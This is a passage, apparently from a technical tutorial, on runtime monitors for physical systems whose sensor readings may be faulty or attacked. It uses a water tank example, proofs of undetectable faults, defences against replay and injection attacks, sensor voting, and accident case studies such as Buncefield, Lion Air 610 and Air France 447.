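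If an operator needs more than "unknown" in such cases, the monitor can estimate how likely each explanation is. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci, Seyster and colleagues, 2011) does this for traces with marked gaps, using a hidden Markov model. The model gives the probability of each transition between states and of each reading in each state. These probabilities can be learned from recorded runs.

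The monitor keeps a probability for each combination of system state and progress towards a violation. At a gap, it advances these probabilities one step for each missing reading. When a reading arrives, the monitor discards the combinations that could not have produced that reading and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. The result is the probability that the system has violated the property.

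For the tank, suppose recordings show that from level 4 the water falls to 3 in 50 per cent of steps, stays at 4 in 40 per cent and overflows in 10 per cent, and that from level 3 it falls to 2 in 30 per cent. The monitor knows that the level is 4, misses one reading and then receives a 2. There are two explanations:

- A normal fall through 3 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
- An overflow has a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because the valve always brings the water to 2.

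The probability of an overflow is therefore 0.1 / (0.15 + 0.1), or 40 per cent, up from 10 per cent before the 2 arrived. An operator who responds to every such case will be wrong six times out of ten. That may be acceptable if the response is to look at the tank, but not if it is to shut down the plant.

The estimate depends heavily on the learned probabilities. If the water overflows from level 4 in only 2 per cent of steps and stays there in 48 per cent, the same readings give 0.02 / (0.15 + 0.02), or about 12 per cent. Overflows are rare, so the recordings contain the least data about their probability. As with the learned predictor in the previous section, these data should come from a better gauge.

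## Why a monitor cannot confirm that its own readings are faithful

Every method for handling damaged readings requires the engineer to state what the channel can do to them, for example that it never loses two readings in a row. A short proof shows that, in general, the monitor can't check this statement or even confirm from its readings that the channel has worked correctly so far.

### The claim and its proof

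Let r be the sequence of readings received so far, and let obs(t) be the readings that a trace t should have produced by now. The channel has been faithful so far if r = obs(t) for the trace t that occurred.

Suppose the system model contains a trace t′ that should have produced readings other than r, and a possible channel fault would turn those readings into r. Then r cannot establish that the channel has been faithful, because the monitor's output depends only on r. If the monitor returns "faithful" when a faithful channel delivers r, it also returns "faithful", wrongly, when t′ occurs and the fault delivers r.

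The proof holds however much memory, computing power or training the monitor has. It also holds if the monitor makes random choices, because the monitor would then return "faithful" with the same probability in both cases.

Readings can sometimes show that the channel has not been faithful, but only if no trace t in the model satisfies obs(t) = r. If such a trace exists, it may be the one that occurred, and a faithful channel would then have delivered exactly these readings. If none exists, the monitor returns the out-of-model verdict, which means that the channel has not been faithful, the model does not contain the real trace, or both.

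Diagnosability has the same limit if a sensor failure is treated as another hidden fault. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) also traces this limit to faulty and fault-free runs that produce the same observations.

### A gauge stuck at 3

Suppose the tank again has the perfect gauge, which shows every level from 0 to 5, and the monitor has the model of how the water moves. At the fourth step, the gauge sticks at 3. The table compares this run with one in which the gauge works and the water stays at 3.

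| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level, working gauge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True level, gauge stuck from step 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Readings in both runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The tank overflows at the sixth step of the second run, but the monitor's verdict on "the level is never 5" remains "unknown". Later overflows won't change the verdict, because the model allows the water to stay at 3 for any length of time.

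If the gauge works, an operator who sees no alarm can infer that the tank has not overflowed so far. With the stuck gauge, the operator makes the same inference and is wrong. At the fourth step, though, the gauge is already broken but its reading is still correct, so the channel has been faithful up to then. A broken sensor is therefore not quite the same as an unfaithful channel, and the monitor can't rule out either.

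A petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed in this way on 11 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes how the level display stopped changing at 3.05 a.m. while petrol kept flowing in. The tank's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Three alarms depended on the displayed level, which stayed below their thresholds, so none went off. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The vapour exploded just after 6.01, injuring more than 40 people.

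### Refutation without attribution

The perfect gauge now shows 1 and then 3. In the model, water at level 1 can rise only to 2, so the verdict is out-of-model. Several things could have happened:

- The water rose from 1 to 2, and the gauge showed 3.
- The water was at 2 when the gauge showed 1, and then rose to 3.
- The water rose from 1 through 2 to 3, and the network lost the middle reading.
- Somebody opened a second inflow pipe that is missing from the model, and the water really did rise from 1 to 3 in one step.

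The channel is at fault in the first three cases and the model is at fault in the fourth. All four produce the same readings, so the monitor cannot determine which case occurred.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury and postulated a planet called Vulcan, but there the mistake was in Newton's theory. Likewise, a rule that attributes every mismatch to the gauge, or every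 mismatch to the model, would sometimes be wrong.

Cimatti and colleagues write that after an out-of-model verdict the assumption about the system needs refining. That follows only if the observations are beyond doubt. Mitsch and Platzer note that only measurements during operation can show whether a model of the physics fits the real system. So engineers check the model and the readings against each other, and a mismatch does not show which to correct.

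Sometimes the immediate response does not depend on the cause. In Mitsch and Platzer's design, a fallback controller takes over when the system appears to deviate from the model. For the tank, it makes sense to close the main inflow after the readings 1 and 3, whether a faulty gauge or an unknown pipe caused them. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to replace the gauge or look for the pipe.

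Without a model of the system, a monitor must treat every sequence of levels as possible. The readings 1, 3 could be faithful, and so could 0, 5, 0, 5. The monitor can reject only a reading that no state produces, such as 7, and to do that it must already assume that the scale ends at 5.

### What probabilities add

Even if an operator needs only a probability that the gauge is faulty, the readings may not help. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that mimics a healthy gauge, meaning that every sequence of readings is exactly as probable with the fault as without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of a fault, 1 to 99, by the probability of the readings with the fault divided by their probability without it. That ratio is always 1, so after a million readings the probability of the fault is still 1 per cent.

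Some faults do change the probabilities. Suppose instead that the gauge has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck from the start, and that a healthy gauge repeats its previous reading with a probability of one half at each step, independently of earlier steps. A stuck gauge always repeats, so each repeat doubles the odds that the gauge is stuck. After ten repeats the odds are 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91 per cent.

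This figure depends on how often the water really stays still. The table adds a calm tank, where a healthy gauge repeats its reading nine times out of ten.

| Repeats in a row | Probability of a stuck gauge, ordinary tank | Probability of a stuck gauge, calm tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 7.7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 66% |

An operator who applies the first column to a calm tank would replace a good gauge most of the time. The figures also depend on the list of faults. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a stuck gauge, a 1 per cent chance of a fault that mimics healthy readings, and a 98 per cent chance of no fault. A single change in the readings rules out a gauge that was stuck from the start, which raises the probability of the mimicking fault from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99.

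However many 3s the gauge shows, the monitor cannot determine that it is stuck, because the water could still be at rest. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) discusses A-diagnosability, a weaker form of diagnosability that requires only that after any fault some continuation reveals it for certain. Intuitively, the monitor then detects every fault with probability one, though with no limit on the delay. The stuck gauge fails even this test. A gauge that shows a random level at every step passes it, because it eventually shows a jump that the model forbids, which proves the fault if the model is right.

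### Undetectable faults in control theory

Control engineers have worked out which faults stay hidden in systems whose state changes continuously. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe such a system with two equations:

E ẋ = A x + B u

y = C x + D u

Here x lists the true state, such as levels and pressures, ẋ is its rate of change, and y lists the readings. The unknown disturbance u covers both accidents and attacks. It acts on the physical system through B, as a leak does, and on the readings through D, as a sensor fault does. The monitor has the matrices E, A and C but not the starting state.

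As in the earlier argument, a disturbance is undetectable if an undisturbed system with some starting state would produce the same readings. For linear systems, subtracting the undisturbed run from the disturbed one gives a more useful form of this condition. The difference is an error in the state that the disturbance sustains while the effect on the readings is exactly zero. Control theorists call such behaviour zero dynamics.

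To find out whether it exists, it is enough to consider errors that grow or shrink at a constant rate s. An undetectable disturbance exists exactly when there are a number s, a pattern x of errors in the state (not all zero) and a pattern g of disturbances such that:

(sE − A) x − B g = 0 and C x + D g = 0

The first equation means that the system's own dynamics and the disturbance together sustain the error at the rate s. The second means that the error and the disturbance cancel in every reading. If s is complex, the error also oscillates. If s has a positive real part, the hidden error grows without limit.

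For example, in a simplified tank, the water level changes continuously, the monitor is given the amount of water the pumps move in and out, and one gauge measures the level. In the equations, E = 1, A = 0 and C = 1.

| Disturbance | Effect on the readings | Detectable |
|---|---|---|
| A leak | They fall although the pumps are off | yes |
| A gauge that drifts downwards | They fall although the pumps are off | yes |
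| A gauge that always shows 1 too little | They match a healthy tank that started 1 lower | no |
| A leak, and a gauge that drifts upwards at the same rate | They match a healthy tank | no |

The third row is the solution with s = 0, where the error neither grows nor shrinks, so the gauge's fault is enough to hide it. In the last row, the leak can empty the tank while the reading stays constant.

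In the first two rows, the monitor detects that something is wrong but can't always tell what, because a leak and a downward drift can produce identical readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some set of k disturbances is unidentifiable if and only if some set of at most 2k disturbances is undetectable. In the tank, a leak and a drift together can be undetectable, so the monitor can't always identify either one when it occurs alone.

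Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at every moment. In a simulated water supply network, they designed an attack that lets such an attacker steal water from a reservoir while the readings look normal. A leak and a gauge fault would seldom cancel so precisely by accident. A constant offset needs no such coincidence, so it is the more realistic worry for an ordinary tank. Noise in the readings doesn't expose any of these disturbances, and it can hide others that stay within its normal range.

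Later work gives conditions under which hidden errors are harmless. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) applies the theory to a vehicle's sideways motion. If the system is strongly observable, meaning that the readings determine the state even when the inputs are unknown, an attacker cannot hide a disturbance of the inputs this way. If the system lacks a weaker property, strong detectability, such an attack can drive the state arbitrarily far off while the readings look the same as without an attack.

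Real monitors usually raise an alarm only when a deviation exceeds a threshold, so a disturbance can stay hidden even if it doesn't cancel out exactly. *On Attack Detection and Identification for the Cyber-Physical System* (2022) shows that in some systems, the harm stays below a certain bound as long as the deviation stays below the threshold. In other systems, an attack can keep the deviation below any threshold and still do as much harm as the attacker wants.

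An attacker also doesn't need to know the system exactly. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) reviews an attack on nonlinear, imperfectly known systems that has a negligible, rather than zero, effect on the readings, and proposes a way to detect it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) considers attacks that target only some of the inputs and have to stay hidden from only some of the outputs.

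### Four ways to check a sensor from its own readings

Many sensors can test themselves. The tank's gauge might feed its own circuit the voltage for level 4 and check that the circuit outputs 4. This test detects a dead circuit but not a jammed float, because the test signal enters after the float.

A better test is to change the water level and check that the reading follows. When the gauge shows 3, the controller opens the inflow for one step and checks that the reading rises to 4. A stuck gauge fails this test, provided that the inflow valve really opened, but a gauge with a constant offset passes. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in linear systems, any disturbance that is undetectable without such a test remains undetectable with it, because the test adds the same response to the disturbed run and to the healthy run it resembles. Such tests do expose a replay attack, in which someone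 feeds the monitor an old recording, because the recording contains no response to the new test signal.

Trusting a self-test also means assuming that the sensor is still in the same condition afterwards. At Buncefield, a separate switch should have shut off the inflow when the petrol rose too high. The switch had a lever for testing, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position after each test. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the installers seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever was left either in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into that position.

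Plausibility checks compare readings with limits on their values, rate of change or relation to other data. They are an everyday form of the out-of-model verdict, and they catch jumps and impossible values by adding a model to the readings. Later versions of Buncefield's gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. Such an alarm might have revealed the stuck gauge before the tank was full.

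That check relies on accurate filling data for the right tank. The depot's supervisors could not directly see the flow rate in the pipeline filling this tank, and there is evidence that they were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Petrol could also flow into a tank while road tankers drew from it, so a steady level did not always mean a fault. Flow data also come from outside the gauge's channel, so they are a different kind of evidence from the gauge's own readings.

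How strongly a long record without errors supports trusting a sensor depends on what people compared its readings with. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, discusses an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's only information about the fuel in her car comes from the gauge. On the first day it shows "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right. On the second day it shows a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has a flawless record and infers from it that the gauge is reliable.

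Philosophers widely agree that Roxanne has not justified this conclusion, but they disagree about where she goes wrong. Barnett argues that she was not entitled to believe even the first reading without some prior reason to think the gauge reliable. Others hold that people may trust a source without such a reason, so they have to say which later step fails, and each looks hard to reject. If the gauge shows "full" and the tank is full, the gauge is right, and ten correct readings are normally good evidence of reliability.

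For a monitor, the dispute makes little practical difference. Roxanne's method gives every gauge a perfect record, including one stuck at "full", so the record can't distinguish good gauges from bad ones. If she had checked the gauge against a dipstick each day, the record would be evidence that the gauge is reliable, assuming the dipstick is accurate and the gauge keeps behaving as it has. A record of readings that always fit the system model is better evidence than Roxanne's record but weaker than the dipstick record. If the model is right, the record rules out faults that would have caused a mismatch by now, but it leaves the probability of a mimicking fault, whose readings also fit the model, practically unchanged.

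Learned anomaly detectors need no list of faults. Engineers train a detector on past readings, and it raises an alarm when new readings look unusual. It can catch faults that nobody thought to describe, such as a gauge that responds a little more slowly every week. But it relies on the sensor having been healthy during training and on the fault changing the pattern of readings. If the gauge already had an offset during training, the detector learns the offset as normal.

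The detector's score is a function of the readings, so the proof applies to it too. If a detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days when the gauge is healthy, it also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of days when the gauge has a fault that mimics healthy readings. The presence or absence of an alarm is therefore no evidence of whether the gauge has that fault.

### When readings can confirm faithfulness

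The proof requires that some fault could have produced the same readings. If no fault could have, the monitor can confirm that the channel has been faithful. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) rules out faults in the system itself in the same way.

Suppose the tank's gauge can fail only through a broken wire, which always produces a blank reading. Then each number that arrives shows that the wire is intact and the reading is correct. If the blank can take up to five steps to appear, and the readings in between may be wrong, a number shows only that readings from more than five steps ago were correct. Every fault in such a gauge shows up within a fixed number of steps, a property Bollig calls bounded diagnosability.

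A very precise model can have the same effect. If the model specifies that the tank is filled to exactly level 4, a reading of 4 is correct, even if the gauge is stuck at 4. But the monitor can then get the level from the model without the gauge. The more the monitor can work out about the level in advance, the more it can confirm about the readings and the less it needs them.

Engineers can often justify a weaker premise than "every fault is visible", and it may still be enough to detect system faults. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (Dong, Yin and Li, 2022) lets the engineer write the premise about the sensors as an LTL formula. The formula might require that a failed sensor never recovers, or that the network never loses more than a certain number of readings in a row. A program then checks whether a monitor could detect every system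 fault within a finite number of steps as long as the sensors obey the formula. The checking time grows exponentially with the number of operators in the formula, but only polynomially with the size of the system model.

Dong and colleagues consider the premise that a reading with infinitely many chances to appear will eventually appear. This premise excludes a sensor that never reports an event, however often it occurs. No finite sequence of readings can refute the premise, because the missing reading might still come. A monitor can therefore depend on a premise about its sensors that it cannot test.

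Any such premise has to come from people who know the hardware, and they can overlook a fault. At Buncefield, neither the installer nor the operator understood what the padlock was for, so if either had listed the possible faults, they would probably have left out a test lever that disables the switch.

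## Checking sensors with evidence from outside the channel

A monitor generally cannot confirm its own readings, so someone has to compare them with evidence from outside the channel. For the tank, that evidence could come from a dipstick, a test signal with a known answer or another gauge. Each check replaces the assumption that the gauge works with another that may be easier to defend. Spot checks usually cost least, followed by tests that use existing equipment, then extra sensors.

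### Spot checks against a trusted measurement

Suppose an operator measures the level with a dipstick once a day. If the dipstick is accurate and agrees with the gauge, the gauge was right at that moment. This check detects a constant offset, which the operator cannot detect from the gauge's readings alone. But between checks, the operator has to assume that the gauge has not changed. If it breaks at a random time, it will be wrong for an average of twelve hours before the next check.

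A gauge stuck at 3 passes a check if the water is at 3, and a gauge whose scale ends at 4 passes at every level except 5. The operator should therefore check at several levels, including the one that matters for the property. Checking at random times is better than checking at fixed times, especially if somebody might tamper with the gauge.

A long record of successful checks supports only a modest claim. If a gauge is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it passes n checks at random times with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. So it takes 299 successful checks, or about ten months of daily ones, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the gauge is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. In general, n successful checks support the claim, at the same confidence, that the gauge is wrong at most about 3/n of the time.

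### Signals with a known answer

Some sensors contain a part whose correct reading is known in advance. Many camera chips, for example, have a few permanently covered pixels that manufacturers use to calibrate black. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, use these pixels to detect attacks that alter the picture by sending radio waves into the camera's cable. Covered pixels should stay dark whatever the scene, apart from slight noise, so the detector raises an alarm when one is too bright. In the best laboratory result, it missed 2.7 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms in 2.7 per cent of normal cases, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal.

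An attacker who changes a large part of the picture must escape detection in many rows of pixels. If the chance of escaping is 90 per cent in each row and the rows are independent, the chance of escaping in all 100 rows is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000.

If the covered pixels stay dark, that is evidence that nobody is disturbing the electronics, provided that any interference with the picture also reaches those pixels. They would also stay dark if someone held a printed photograph in front of the lens, so they are not evidence that the scene is real.

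A sensor without such a part can switch itself off for a moment. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) describes Zhang and Rasmussen's method, which switches the sensor off at secret times and checks whether something is still altering the measurements. If the tank's controller cuts the power to the gauge and the monitor still receives a 3, the 3 is coming from a source other than the gauge.

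The earlier test of changing the inflow and checking that the reading follows can also run continuously. The controller then varies the inflow slightly according to a secret random sequence, called a watermark, which a replayed recording does not match. In a model of a three-tank system, *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) found that without a watermark, the monitor never detected a replay. A stronger watermark raised the detection rate but worsened control of the tanks.

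*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017) reports the same contrast on industrial control equipment, where the detector caught a replay only when a watermark was used. Attackers who learned to imitate the system's response evaded a watermark whose statistics stayed constant. Varying the statistics helped detect some of them, but those with the best model of the system still stayed below the alarm threshold most of the time. A watermark therefore works only if the attacker cannot work out the correct response in time.

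### Physical challenge and response

Active sensors emit energy and measure what comes back. An ultrasonic level gauge, for example, times the echo from the water's surface. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, detect fake signals by having the sensor stop emitting at random moments. A genuine echo then stops too, but an attacker sending a fake echo needs time to notice the pause and switch off. Any signal the sensor receives in the meantime reveals the attack.

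The test used a wheel-speed sensor of the kind found in anti-lock brakes, with an extra magnetic coil as the attacker. At 10,000 samples per second, the detector reliably recognised the attack if the attacker took 500 to 700 microseconds to react. At 30,000 samples per second, a delay of 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Commercially available coils strong enough for such an attack take much longer than 200 microseconds to react.

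The method assumes that the attacker cannot reach the sensor's hardware and that the measured object is genuine. It also needs an accurate model of how the signal fades when the sensor stops emitting. Temperature and ageing can make the model less accurate, which makes attacks harder to detect. The method does not work on passive sensors, such as thermometers and float gauges, because they emit no signal to pause. In the tank example, a pause would expose an ultrasonic gauge stuck at 3, because the gauge would still show a level when there was no echo. A badly calibrated gauge would pass the same test.

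*Physical Sensing Verification for Cognitive ISAC against UAV Spoofing via Digital Twins* (2026) reports simulated error rates for a similar check. A radio system has to decide whether a target is real or faked with replayed signals. It sends a probe and compares the response with what a digital model of the surroundings predicts. If the response only weakly supports a real target, the system sends a second probe and acts only if that one confirms the target.

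The system acted on none of 768 replays and held back on 1 of 768 genuine targets, a detection rate of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.13 per cent. With no misses in 768 replays, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4 per cent on the miss rate, as long as real conditions resemble the simulated ones.

Further tests showed how much the probe's accuracy depends on that condition. With a wall only 5 centimetres thick, the probe accepted 13 per cent of replays. When the targets reflected four times as much power as expected, one version of the decision rule rejected every genuine target, while a more lenient version rejected none.

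### A second sensor

Suppose at most q sensors are faulty and each healthy one shows the true level. With q + 1 sensors, at least one is healthy, so the readings all agree only if they are all correct. Two gauges are therefore enough to detect a single fault, including a constant offset, but not to tell which gauge has it.

Even healthy gauges have small errors. If each can be off by up to Δ, two healthy gauges can differ by up to 2Δ, so the monitor should raise an alarm only when they differ by more than that. A faulty gauge can then be off by up to 3Δ without an alarm, if the healthy one is off by Δ in the same direction.

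On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), lists nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

One of the problems was MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A very high angle can mean that the aircraft is about to stall. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) reports that mechanics had replaced the sensor the day before the crash, and that the installation left it with an unnoticed error of 21 degrees. The mechanics would have found the error if they had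 held the new sensor at a known angle and compared the reading.

MCAS could not tell from this one sensor whether the nose really was too high or the reading had a constant error. The copilot's side had its own sensor, and Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's read over 20 degrees higher. A monitor that compared the two could have inferred that at least one was wrong, though not which, and that would have been enough to keep MCAS switched off.

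Boeing later changed MCAS so that it turns on only if its two sensors agree. This check fails if both sensors have the same error at the same time. MCAS is also unavailable whenever the sensors disagree, even if the aircraft is close to a stall. Two sensors are therefore most useful where doing nothing is a safe response.

### Three sensors and a vote

If the system has to keep working with up to q faulty sensors, the monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors in total, so that at least q + 1 are healthy and form a majority. With only 2q, the votes could split evenly between two values.

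When healthy gauges differ slightly, the monitor can use the median. With at most q faulty gauges out of 2q + 1, the median lies between the lowest and the highest healthy reading. If it were higher than every healthy reading, the median and the q readings above it would all be faulty, which is q + 1 faults, one more than the limit. The same argument applies at the lower end.

A vote corrects faults but does not improve the observation map. Suppose the tank has three gauges, at most one of them faulty, and all three scales end at 4.

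| True level | Readings | What the monitor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with one gauge stuck at 1 | 3, 3, 1 | The level is 3 and the third gauge is faulty |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | The level is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 4 | The level is 4 or 5 |

In the last row, all three gauges work as specified and agree, but the tank is overflowing. Adding more gauges of the same kind would not reveal the overflow. The monitor can still prove it one step later if it has the model in which only an overflow leads from 4 to 2. Detecting it at once requires a sensor that responds to level 5, such as a float switch at the rim. If one switch may fail, voting requires three switches.

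### Sensors that measure different things

Most plants have sensors for several quantities, such as levels, flows and pressures, which physical laws connect. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, determine how many faulty sensors a monitor can correct in such a system. They describe it with two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

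y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the true state, y lists the readings, and e lists the errors. At most q sensors are faulty, and their errors can take any value. The set of faulty sensors is unknown but does not change.

A sensor distinguishes two possible starting states if its correct readings would differ between them at one or more steps. The monitor can recover the true state exactly when every pair of different states is distinguished by more than 2q sensors.

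Suppose only 2q sensors distinguish state *a* from state *b*, and split them into two groups of q. If the true state is *a*, the first group can be faulty and show what it would show in *b*. If the true state is *b*, the second group can be faulty and show what it would show in *a*. In both cases, the first group shows *b*, the second shows *a*, and all other sensors show the same readings, so no monitor can determine the true state from them.

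*Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives an equivalent condition from Shoukry and Tabuada, which is that the remaining readings must still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. Detecting a fault without correcting it only requires that the remaining readings determine the state after any q sensors are removed. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses this weaker condition to exclude undetectable attacks. If each sensor shows the whole state, the conditions require at least 2q + 1 sensors for correction and q + 1 for detection.

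Suppose a tank fills at a constant but unknown rate and has three level gauges and two flow meters.

| Difference between two states | Sensors that show it | Faults the monitor can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same inflow, different level | 3 level gauges | 1 |
| Different inflow | 3 level gauges, because the level changes at a different speed, and 2 flow meters | 2 |

The monitor can determine the inflow even if any two of the five sensors are faulty, but it can determine the level only if at most one is. The flow meters don't help with the level because their readings are the same whether the tank is full or empty.

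A monitor may therefore tolerate more faults if it needs only part of the state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applies this to mobile networks in which a monitor replaces an untrusted controller with a safe one when the network gets close to a dangerous state. For noise-free readings, he proves that the monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels exactly when the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. In his example network, the monitor can tolerate one corrupted channel if it must recover the full state, two if it must recognise an outage in a single cell, and three if it must track the total load.

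Trusted channels can help even more. Al-Eryani's monitor receives some measurements from phones, which an attacker may control, and others from counters inside the base station. With three counters that no phone can influence, the number of corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate rises from two to six. The three counters determine the state on their own, so every other channel can be wrong, but the argument for safety then depends entirely on them. Encryption and authentication do not make the phones' reports trustworthy in this way, since they can prove which phone sent a report but not that the report is true.

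If a system fails the condition, the monitor can still track every state that fits the readings and hand over control as soon as one of them is dangerous. This keeps the network safe, but an attacker can cause unnecessary handovers when the network is close to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that no monitor can correct faults in half or more of the sensors, and that almost every choice of the matrices A and C allows correction of any number below that limit, which means up to two faulty sensors out of five. The tank above is an exception because its flow meters do not respond to the level. Engineered systems often have such exact zeros in their matrices, so it is unsafe to assume that a given system reaches the maximum.

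Small modelling errors can hide an exception. A model fitted to recorded data might indicate that each flow meter responds to the level by 0.001 units per unit of water. All five sensors then count as showing a difference in level, and the calculated number of correctable faults rises from one to two. In practice, noise would hide such a weak response. Al-Eryani found that an error of less than 1 per cent in the model could change the calculated number threefold. He therefore recommends stating the weakest response that counts as a response.

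Finding the smallest set of faulty sensors that explains the readings can also take a long time. A straightforward method checks up to 2ᵖ sets for p sensors, or about a billion for 30 sensors, and the problem is computationally hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a fast method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of faulty sensors, but it may correct fewer faults.

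### Failures with a common cause

All these bounds assume that at most q sensors are faulty at once. Whether that is plausible depends mostly on whether the sensors can fail for the same reason.

Suppose each of three gauges has a probability of 0.001 of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail, so that the vote can go wrong, is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 0.000003. Now suppose 5 per cent of each gauge's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut or the same calibration mistake. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, about 17 times the figure for independent failures.

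| Arrangement | Probability that a majority fails |
|---|---|
| One gauge | 0.001 |
| Three gauges, all failures independent | 0.000003 |
| Three gauges, 5% of failures shared | 0.000053 |
| Five gauges, 5% of failures shared | 0.000050 |
| Three gauges, 1% of failures shared | 0.000013 |

Adding two more gauges of the same kind hardly helps, but reducing the shared part of the failures from 5 to 1 per cent makes a failed majority about four times less likely. Shared failures can also be harder to notice, because three gauges with the same calibration error agree perfectly, without the disagreement that independent failures usually cause.

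In this example, independent failures would become the main concern only if the shared part were below about 0.3 per cent. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would need about a thousand recorded gauge failures, none of them shared, to support that figure from records alone. Few operators have such records, so the figure usually comes from judgement.

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board after ice had probably blocked its airspeed probes. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), describes three probes that each fed a separate speed calculation but were all in the same air. When that air contains more ice crystals than the probes' heating can melt, the crystals build up inside and the measured speed drops, usually for a minute or two.

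The flight control computers handled the three speeds by these rules:

- Normally, they used the median.
- If one speed deviated too far from the other two, they rejected it and used the average of the remaining two.
- If those two then differed too much, they rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer protections.
- They also switched to that mode if the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

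The last rule can detect a sudden drop even when all three probes agree, a case in which voting fails. It does not detect a slow drift that affects all three equally.

On Flight 447, the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system reacted as designed when it rejected the data. The monitor correctly detected that the speeds were unreliable, but it could not determine the true speed without a majority of healthy probes. The pilots did not connect the loss of speed data with the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognise the stall that followed. BEA reviewed seventeen similar events and found that crews rarely used that procedure.

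Measurements of another kind could have given a monitor more evidence. In an example from BEA, an A330 flies at an airspeed of 461 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 431 knots. Inertial sensors provide the ground speed without relying on probes in the air. If ice reduces the calculated airspeed to 182 knots, the two speeds imply a tailwind of 249 knots. A monitor could reject such a sudden change in the wind and use the last plausible wind to estimate the airspeed. That estimate assumes that the wind stays roughly the same, so it becomes less reliable over time.

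The stall warning depended on the probes too, although it used separate angle-of-attack sensors. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angles as invalid and the warning could not sound. This rule prevents false warnings when there is too little airflow for the sensors to work. But measured speeds can also fall below 60 knots in a deep stall, so the warning's silence at those speeds doesn't show whether the aircraft is stalled.

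For the tank, an engineer could combine a float gauge, an ultrasonic gauge and a pressure sensor at the bottom. This costs more than three identical gauges, since each kind needs its own spare parts and calibration. A jammed float or a design flaw in one kind of gauge would not affect the other two, but all three may still share a power supply, a network or a technician. The pressure sensor also adds the assumption that the liquid has the expected density; if it doesn't, the level reading will be wrong.

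### Recording the remaining trust in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It should present a monitor's verdict together with the premises the verdict depends on. For the tank with three gauges, an engineer might claim, "If the monitor raises no alarm, the tank has not overflowed, provided that at most one gauge is wrong at a time and every healthy gauge can show level 5." The engineer can then list each premise with its evidence and the events that should prompt a new review.

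| Premise | Evidence | What could still be wrong | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
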